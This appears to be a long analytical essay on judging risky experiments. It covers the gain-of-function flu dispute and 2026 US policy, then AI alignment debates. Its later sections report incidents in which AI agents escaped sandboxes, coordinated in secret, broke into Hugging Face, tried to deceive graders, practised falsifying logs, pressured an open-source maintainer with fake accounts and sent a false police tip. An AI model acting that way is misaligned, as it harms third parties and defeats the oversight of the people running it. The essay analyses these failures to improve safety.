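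Fouchier's precautions also protect only people in his laboratory. In three accidents at the CDC in 2014, staff sent out material that they wrongly believed was harmless. It contained live anthrax in one case, possibly live Ebola virus in another, and an undetected H5N1 contaminant in the third. The workers who received it had no reason to use airtight cabinets or take antiviral drugs.

Fouchier is right that a record drawn mostly from other laboratories and organisms is a poor guide to the risk at his own laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that assessors should make some allowance for his precautions. If the cabinets and training reduce the risk tenfold, and the drugs and quarantine reduce it tenfold again, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range falls to between 20 and 14,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier's own figure is much harder to believe, because it combines seven estimates,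 several of them guesses, and the chance that one is badly wrong is far greater than one in 33 billion.

### If the ferret virus is harmless to people

Fouchier thought the viruses might also be much less deadly to people than H5N1. Many mild human infections probably went unreported, which would make the true death rate lower than 60%. None of the six ferrets that caught his virus through the air had died, but a result from so few animals is compatible with a death rate as high as 46%.

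He also argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less efficiently among people. This reduces the risk but also weakens the case for doing the experiment. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a scenario in which only a quarter of the viruses made this way were dangerous to humans. Expected deaths would fall by three-quarters, but officials who used the results to choose which natural strains to worry about would pick the wrong ones at least three times out of four, and might neglect a more dangerous strain.

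Some evidence suggests that ferrets are a fairly good guide to how flu spreads between people. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues, 2015) found that strains which spread well through the air between ferrets tended to spread well between people, although experiments with only a few ferrets give imprecise results. This supports the claimed benefits of the research, but it also suggests that an escape would be more dangerous. An applicant can't reasonably assume that ferret results apply to humans when describing the benefits but not when describing the risks.

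### The flu that came back in 1977

The H1N1 type of flu disappeared from people in 1957, when another type replaced it. In May 1977 H1N1 reappeared in northeast China and soon spread through the Soviet Union and the rest of the world. It mostly infected people under about 20, who had never been exposed to it and had no immunity. The illness was usually mild, and estimates of the death toll vary widely.

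Flu viruses change constantly as they circulate, but the 1977 virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Someone had probably kept it in a freezer. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes its return to an accidental release from laboratory work, and notes that many samples were sensitive to temperature, as weakened viruses for live vaccines often are. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* gives a laboratory accident as the most likely explanation but also allows for an escape from a vaccine trial.

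Fouchier objected that nobody knows what happened in 1977. Laboratories then had limited containment, and researchers were deliberately giving live flu strains to people. He concluded that the episode does not show that a virus escaped from a modern high-containment laboratory.

He is right about this, and one event can't provide an accident rate either. But the episode is relevant to the next factor in the calculation, the chance that an infection will spread, because a flu virus that had almost certainly come out of storage went around the world. It also makes it hard to accept Fouchier's statement that no release has been recorded in more than a century of flu research. If the source was a vaccine trial, the people responsible were trying to protect the public from flu, as the H5N1 researchers were.

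### The official assessment

In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. The pause followed the CDC accidents and the discovery of forgotten smallpox samples in a government laboratory. Eighteen projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) may have fallen under it.

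NIH then paid Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to assess the risks and benefits. Its report, finished in 2016, ran to about 1,000 pages. Gryphon mostly compared modified viruses with natural ones and asked how much each modification would add to the danger. The report did not settle how often a laboratory would start a pandemic, largely because there was too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes.

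This reduced the amount of research in dispute, though it did not settle the disagreement between Fouchier and his critics. Gryphon found that only a few kinds of modification would greatly increase the risk of a pandemic, such as making some viruses more transmissible. Other work called "gain-of-function" was much less worrying and sometimes hard to replace, such as adapting flu strains to grow well enough for vaccine production. The government's advisory board agreed in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

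### Would a safer experiment answer the same question?

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, applied a rule from the Nuremberg Code. An experiment that endangers human life must offer humanitarian benefits that outweigh the risk and that no safer method could provide. Nicholas Evans, Lipsitch and Meira Levinson developed this argument in 2015. A reviewer doesn't need to know the chance of an escape to judge whether a safer study would provide the same benefits. If it would, the dangerous one is unjustified even if Fouchier's estimate is correct.

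NIH had also commissioned Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia, to analyse the ethics. He proposed judging a study by eight principles: how important its question is, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, how far researchers have minimized the risks, whether anyone could manage them, how just the study is, how democratically decisions about it are made, how good the evidence is and how widely the study is accepted internationally. None of these is a strict requirement. A study can do better or worse on each, and its overall performance places it on a scale from praiseworthy to unacceptable.

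This is more realistic than a checklist that every study has to pass, since few studies would satisfy all eight principles completely. But it lets a strong score on one principle make up for a weak score on another. Selgelid says the more important a study is, the more willing we should be to accept risks that may be unmanageable. Researchers rarely describe their own work as unimportant, so a reviewer who follows him should ask someone other than the researchers to judge its importance. On safer alternatives, the stricter rule is better, because there is no reason to accept more danger for the same benefit.

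Whether safer research can answer the same question depends on how the question is defined. If the question is whether H5N1 can become able to spread through the air between mammals, only making such a virus could prove it. Researchers can learn much about which changes matter by studying natural strains, or one viral protein at a time on a disabled virus, but they can't get proof this way. If the question is how to protect people from bird flu, the proof is much less useful. A government can decide to stockpile vaccine because H5N1 *might* become able to spread, as several had done before 2011.

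Lipsitch and Galvani favoured alternatives to the experiments because they were thinking about public health. Supporters more often had the biological question in mind. The public bears the risk, so the reviewer should ask how the public would benefit. The ferret experiments probably failed that test, while the work on vaccine strains passed.

### From a pause to a ban

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the US health department introduced a framework for reviewing such research before funding it. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes the framework as covering work that made a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, if the result was likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness or death in people. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) wanted the government to publish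 its reviews before the experiments began and to seek a common international approach.

A broader policy in May 2024 came close to satisfying both sides. Science reported that Inglesby called it "a very big step forward", while the American Society for Microbiology, which had worried about excessive regulation, thought it struck a good balance. Lipsitch gave it an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) in the New York Times, and was disappointed that the public would not receive detailed information about the risky work.

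That policy never took effect. It was due to begin on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order allowed 120 days to write a new policy. Writing it took more than 14 months. Meanwhile, NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and suspended projects that might qualify.

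The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 28 July 2026. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the organism more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccination against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
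- making it more stable or better at spreading
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated organism

The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses in farm trade. This second condition has to exclude a lot of research, because ordinary virology often produces one of the seven outcomes to a small degree.

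Researchers first classify their own proposals in writing. If a project might fall under the ban, a committee of at least five experts at their institution helps them prepare a risk assessment and a plan for avoiding the forbidden outcomes. A single federal review body, with specialists in fields from microbiology to law enforcement, then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their projects are not dangerous. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

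If an experiment unexpectedly appears to meet the definition, the researchers must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. This stopping rule is clearer than most, but stopping does not destroy the new organism, which may already exist by then.

### What the ban leaves open

Under the policy, research has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with more than trivial likelihood. Outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely" do not count. This standard is reasonable for judging what an experiment might create, but it would be a poor one for judging an escape. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at no more than about one in 1,000 per laboratory-year. Most people would call that highly unlikely, but Lipsitch and Inglesby used it to reach their estimate of 1.4 million expected deaths.

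The ban is also less absolute than it sounds. The policy states that no circumstances justify such research, but a footnote to the definition tells reviewers to weigh the benefits of developing medical countermeasures against the possible harm. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same proposal is banned.

The policy only encourages institutions that receive no federal money for life sciences to follow its rules. Institutions that do receive it must report their privately funded work of this kind every year, but the policy doesn't forbid that work. Officials are considering further rules for private research, though according to the policy, stopping all of it would require new laws. The policy doesn't cover a laboratory abroad with its own funding, such as Fouchier's if it had no American money.

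Purely computational work is also exempt unless it involves a foreign country or organization on a list of concerns. A researcher may design a more dangerous virus on a computer, but the policy applies to a proposal to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that a government group will monitor the combined use of biology and AI, but that the policy does not ban using AI in hazardous projects. Exempting computational work makes sense if making the virus is the hard part, but a design, like a published method, can't be recalled.

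NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy as the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives (Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). The ASM, which had welcomed the 2024 rules, warned that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the country should instead invest in safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). That proposal is strong if precautions work nearly as well as Fouchier assumed, but weak if accidents happen mainly when people bypass them.

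Some experts who agree on the danger also dislike the wording. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch said agencies could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the wording was meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-prevention consultant Brenna Doran asked which gap in the existing safeguards another committee would fill.

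Much depends on guidance that the policy left to the agencies. The policy gave two deadlines for this guidance, mid-November in one place and mid-January in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept suspended projects on hold until the guidance and the review body were in place. In August NIH (2026) also proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines, the rules Chargaff had protested against in 1976, with a biosafety policy covering all biological hazards. Better containment could make some permitted research safer, whatever happens to the ban.

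### Deciding while the estimates disagree

After more than a decade, experts still disagree about the chance of an escape, but a reviewer can weight each estimate by how likely it is to be right. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that Fouchier is right and a 10% chance that the true figure is 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, the bottom of his critics' range. The overall estimate is then about 200 expected deaths per laboratory-year, nearly all of it from the view the reviewer considers unlikely. As Kent said of the colliders, no government would approve an experiment certain to kill that many bystanders.

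Fouchier also argued that nature is far more dangerous than his laboratory, because flu pandemics have arisen naturally about every 30 years. This can't excuse an avoidable risk by itself, but it shows how much good the research might do. If a natural pandemic kills 3 million people every 30 years, the average is 100,000 deaths a year. One laboratory's work would have to prevent 0.2% of those deaths each year to make up for 200 expected deaths, or 2% to make up for 2,000. If the expected deaths were 1.4 million, even preventing every natural flu death would not make up for them.

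Nobody has shown that the ferret experiments prevented any of those deaths, let alone 0.2% of them. The question of safer alternatives therefore did more to settle this case than the risk calculations. It gave good reason to keep the vaccine work and to refuse the ferret experiments unless their supporters could show a benefit that safer research could not provide. This reasoning didn't persuade people who value the biological discovery for itself, and it didn't establish who should decide. The experiments took place in the Netherlands and the United States, the virus could have spread anywhere, and no international body had the authority to refuse the experiments.

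## Worked case: autonomous AI systems and learning from small failures

AI developers rely heavily on trial and error. They train a model, watch what it does and retrain it if it misbehaves. Increasingly, they run models as agents, which work on a task for hours or days with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Agents have often been misaligned without doing lasting harm, so developers have had many chances to learn. Some researchers expect trial and error to make much more powerful systems safe too. Others think it will stop working when it is most needed.

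### The attempt with no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that people will have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". He and Nate Soares expanded the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline, the argument is:

1. Developers will eventually build an AI system that could overpower everyone who tried to stop it.
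2. If its goals conflict with people's, it will use that power, and nobody will be in a position to correct it.
3. Developers therefore have to align the system before it has the power.
4. Until then, they can observe only weaker systems, or a system with no real chance of winning.
5. Good behaviour under those conditions is weak evidence of how a system would behave if it could win.

An alignment method therefore has to work the first time anyone really needs it, even though nobody could have tested it under those conditions beforehand.

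There are two main reasons to distrust good behaviour in a system that can't yet overcome human control. If the system understands its situation, it has a reason to behave well until it can, much as a dishonest bank clerk has a reason to act honestly until he gets the vault key. A more capable system also has options that weaker systems lacked, so training and testing haven't covered them.

Yudkowsky thinks people could solve AI alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but good solutions often come late. Builders of neural networks long used an S-shaped function to set how strongly each artificial neuron responds. A simpler function, flat up to a threshold and then rising in a straight line, works better, but researchers took decades to discover, test and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects the first attempt to align a dangerous system to depend on a similarly inferior early method.

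### What the critics reject

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, agrees with much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that powerful AI systems have "a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity" and that there may be no clear warning beforehand. He also accepts that the first critical attempt has to succeed. But he thinks people can learn a good deal from earlier attempts, because researchers can produce alignment failures in small models, see which remedies work, and improve them using ordinary research methods.

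Christiano thinks the lack of a second try creates more difficulty for institutions than for science. If a company's current system works well enough to sell, the company can build a more powerful one without having solved alignment. This makes his reply less reassuring, and its strength also depends on how closely the critical system resembles earlier ones. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* expects gradual, predictable improvement followed by a jump to superintelligence, in which case most of the lessons would come from before the jump.

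In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to an earlier step in the argument, the idea that a sufficiently capable system will be able to overpower everyone. They distinguish capability from power, which depends on access to money, machinery and other computers. They expect institutions to grant that access slowly, after a system has proved reliable in less important work. They would rely more on defences outside the model, such as monitoring and limits on access, than on making each model trustworthy. They also want society to be resilient, able to absorb failures and recover.

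OpenAI rejects the claim that weaker systems are a poor guide to stronger ones. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases more capable models in steps and learns from how people use each one. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company said it had once expected human-level AI to arrive at a single decisive moment, but now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe.

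Learning from small failures is sensible for faults that grow gradually. But one in a series of small improvements can still enable a system to win a conflict with humans. The doses in the Rennes drug trial also rose in steps, and the lower doses produced no warning signs.

### If failure is certain

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) that safety measures make the outcome worse if three assumptions hold: AI systems will eventually fail, more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, and safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. Better boots would similarly harm a climber who is certain to fall, because he would get higher before falling.

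Suppose that an AI system's power doubles every year, that the harm from a failure is proportional to its power, and that a failure today would do one unit of harm. A safety measure that postpones the failure by three years raises the harm to eight units. If the measure also has a probability *s* of preventing the failure for good, the expected harm is

8 × (1 − *s*),

which is less than one unit only if *s* is above 87.5%.

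Most people who work on AI safety reject the assumption that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues reply that fallible people must implement every safety measure, and that imperfect protection will eventually fail. Other opponents accept that systems will fail but expect safety measures to reduce the harm from a failure at any given level of power. In the example, a measure that reduced the harm more than eightfold would be worth having even if it prevented no failures. The argument also doesn't apply if a failure today would kill everyone, because the harm could hardly grow and the delay would give people three more years.

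The argument also holds only if an early failure leads developers to make lasting changes. If they repair the damage and carry on as before, the larger failure still comes, and they have suffered the small one as well.

### Does alignment training carry over?

In an exchange with Christiano on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, Yudkowsky said his main worry was whether their disagreement would be testable before "the mission-critical stage". Nobody can yet test the whole disagreement, but people have begun to test whether good behaviour a model learns in one situation carries over to another.

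In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) reported experiments on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its misbehaviour on one such test fell to about zero, even though the training had taught it to give advice rather than to act. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training on cases that closely resembled the test was less useful, because it improved the model's score on that test but not its conduct in separate audits.

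This is good evidence for Christiano's view that ordinary research can make progress on alignment. It also shows how a developer could correct a failure, repeat the test that had revealed it, and wrongly conclude from the better score that the model has improved.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, since a method can work on one test of unfamiliar dilemmas and still fail elsewhere. Developers can't yet predict which lessons will carry over to new situations.

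### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A research model that OpenAI had never intended to release did most of this.

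OpenAI invited three outside investigators: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organization. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack, and a few refused. The agents that joined often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical.

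Most of the agents hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems about how to deceive an automated grader, which they expected to check how they had got their answers. They weren't looking for the answers themselves, because they had already found a way to work those out by cheating. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also ran small tests to practise falsifying the record of their own actions.

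OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet. In early July, the agents' activity took down an internal server, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or realize what it meant. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

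Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. Three days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 20 July they connected the alert to the break-in. OpenAI already used automatic monitors to read agents' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It later ran its current monitor on the records and found that the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

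The company then paused some training, isolated its sandboxes more thoroughly, and required this monitoring for its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good stopping rule because staff don't have to prove that something is wrong before they stop.

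OpenAI also learned that impossible tasks were part of the cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their board. Agents with an impossible task and a large budget kept trying increasingly risky methods. The company is now training models to report a broken task, or stop, instead of looking for another way to pass.

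But the underlying fault was reward hacking, an old problem in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. About ten years earlier, a program playing a boat-racing game had learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. OpenAI had invested heavily in preventing reward hacking, yet it was a main cause of the break-in. In one of the training runs behind the research model, complex forms of cheating had been rewarded and had become more common. The company had learned from a decade of small failures to expect cheating, but not to expect hundreds of agents to organize it together.

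The incident also shows a limit of iterative deployment. In a later test, OpenAI found that a model could be over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls than without them. Customers use models with those controls, so a good record in customer use is weak evidence of how an unreleased model will behave without the controls.

### A British test reaches a real software project

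On 25 July, a few days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, agents in a British test began to act against real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked them to break into a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so the agents could download tools, and had switched off filters that normally block misuse.

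In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the company's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

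AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had been watching the test as it ran. Some faulty task descriptions also made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, but in other runs the model broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to complete the task.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Staged testing can fail like this even if nobody deliberately relaxes a condition, because a precaution adequate at one stage may be too weak at the next. AISI now requires a reason for allowing internet access, checks that agents can solve their tasks as intended, and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

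Researchers at AISI then replayed the incident in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They restarted the model at the point just before it submitted the malicious code, giving it a summary of its earlier work. To this summary they added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. In some runs they let the model carry on, and in others they asked it about the situation.

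With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it outright not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

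Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would do real harm, so ignorance can't explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they would need details of the training to check. If they are right, a model could answer thousands of questions about right and wrong well, and its developer still wouldn't know how it will act during a long, difficult task. The proposal that an agent should ask a mentor about unfamiliar situations has the same problem, because the agent has to recognize those situations while it works and might not, even if it can when asked directly.

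The results for newer models are mixed. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays, but it reasoned more often that it might be in an alignment test, which may explain part of the improvement. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model took such actions more often than its two predecessors, even though this behaviour had just caused so much trouble. According to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), the safeguards that AISI had switched off would probably have blocked much of this. Much of Astra's training may also have come before the July incidents.

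### A false tip to the police

Anthropic had missed failures of its own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

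Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of these cases. It missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, from January 2026, which staff found only in August while gathering records for METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The outside investigation was useful before it began, because preparing for it led Anthropic to look again.

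On 18 July, another Claude model, Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page asked for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model filled in the police department's form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

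Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. Adding forms to the list is easy, but listing everything an agent might do on a random web page is much harder, which is why developers want models to apply the purpose of a rule to cases it doesn't mention.

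The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and made it public on 9 October in a report on several unintended actions by its models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police criticized the company for taking two months. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

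### Noticed late, and stopped by other people

The delays in noticing these failures varied widely.

| Incident | Began | What led to its discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people targeted in AISI's test | 25 July | Unusual data leaving AISI's systems | 3 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | A security alert at OpenAI | 8 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic's test logs | 72 days |
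| Fourth case of unauthorized access by Claude | January | Gathering records for METR | About 7 months |

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandboxes, Anthropic's models were connected to the internet by mistake, and AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. But in his view they shared one failing: "You just don't test without monitoring." Developers can fix this without any advance in alignment, and all three organizations have started to.

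The damage stayed small partly because of people and systems outside the tests. A volunteer maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a spam filter caught the false tip. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who want society to depend on such defences. The evidence fits less well with their expectation that institutions will control how much power AI systems get, since OpenAI's agents acquired access that nobody had granted. AISI also warns that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly stopped the agent, and might not stop a more capable one.

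The incidents were also correctable, since staff could stop the agents, rebuild servers and change the rules for later tests. But OpenAI's first correction, in early July, removed the message board and left the agents able to build another. Correcting a failure properly requires knowing its cause, so METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

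The Hugging Face investigation shows how difficult that is. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI studied the training itself, but outsiders would need to know all three things to predict the next failure. There were also so many records that Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to analyse them, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

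### What a small failure can't reveal

Christiano was right that people can learn from weaker systems. Without a catastrophe, developers learned from the failures of 2026 that impossible tasks make agents more likely to break rules, that agents meant to work alone may find ways to cooperate, and that a model's behavior can differ from its answers about right and wrong.

The same failures are weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view. He expects a system to hide its intentions if it is capable enough to benefit from doing so, and these agents mostly left their reasoning readable. But both sides expected systems like these to fail openly, and a future system might fail this way whether it is harmless or at an early stage of becoming dangerous.

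Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, doubts that later warnings will be so clear. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the simpler cheating of six months earlier to an AI takeover. Nobody knows how to measure that distance, and a reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. Her stronger argument is that the agents tried to deceive an automated grader, not people, and that the investigators might have found much less if agents this capable had concentrated on deceiving people.

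Correcting a model's failures can make the evidence about its safety less reliable. Suppose that a model has 100 faults, of which its developers can detect 90. If they correct 89 of those, the number they can detect drops by about 99%, from 90 to one. But the model still has 11 faults, and the share that is hidden has risen from a tenth to nearly all. The model is much safer than it was, but less safe than its developers would conclude from the faults they can detect. The problem is worse if training against visible cheating also teaches the model to cheat less visibly.

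The record also comes entirely from systems that could not have overpowered anyone. A system that would never seize control can behave the same way as one that would do so only if it were sure to succeed, as long as neither could succeed. Developers who wanted to tell them apart by experiment would have to give the system either a real opportunity to seize control, which is the irreversible trial itself, or a simulated one that it mistakes for real. Simulations are becoming less useful for this as models improve. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it too often recognized that it was in a simulation.

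A developer with a good record of finding and correcting small failures can therefore reasonably run similar agents under similar conditions. To run a far more capable one, it would also need evidence that doesn't depend on the system's behavior when it may know it is being watched. That evidence could come from barriers that would hold even if the system tried to get past them, or from a way to examine its goals directly. The barriers in July did not hold against much weaker systems, and nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably from its inner workings.

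## Worked case: AI that builds better AI

AI companies now use agents much like the ones in these incidents to build their next models. The agents write code, run experiments and increasingly choose what to try next. If people eventually stop taking any part in this work, the result will be full recursive self-improvement. The companies are automating their research without knowing how far or how fast it will go, and some of their leaders say the worst outcome could be permanent. A reviewer can therefore judge the plan as a try-and-see experiment, even though no company has submitted it for outside approval.

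### What the companies are doing

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems that May. Before February 2025 the share was a few per cent. The typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly exaggerates the productivity gain.

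Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Claude was weaker at deciding which experiments to run. To measure this, Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. It preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. When the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

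According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Anthropic now publishes this share in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with figures on how well people oversee its agents.

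METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's progress. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

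In "When AI builds itself", Anthropic describes how most AI progress happens: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again." This is trial and error, and the company says Claude now excels at exactly that kind of work.

### How the loop could speed up

In September 2026, 22 researchers examined whether automating AI R&D could cause an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), describes a loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds still better systems.

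OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) per day, and models use about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a day. If AI systems that matched expert AI researchers needed no more computing power than today's models, OpenAI could run enough of them to do the work of about 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

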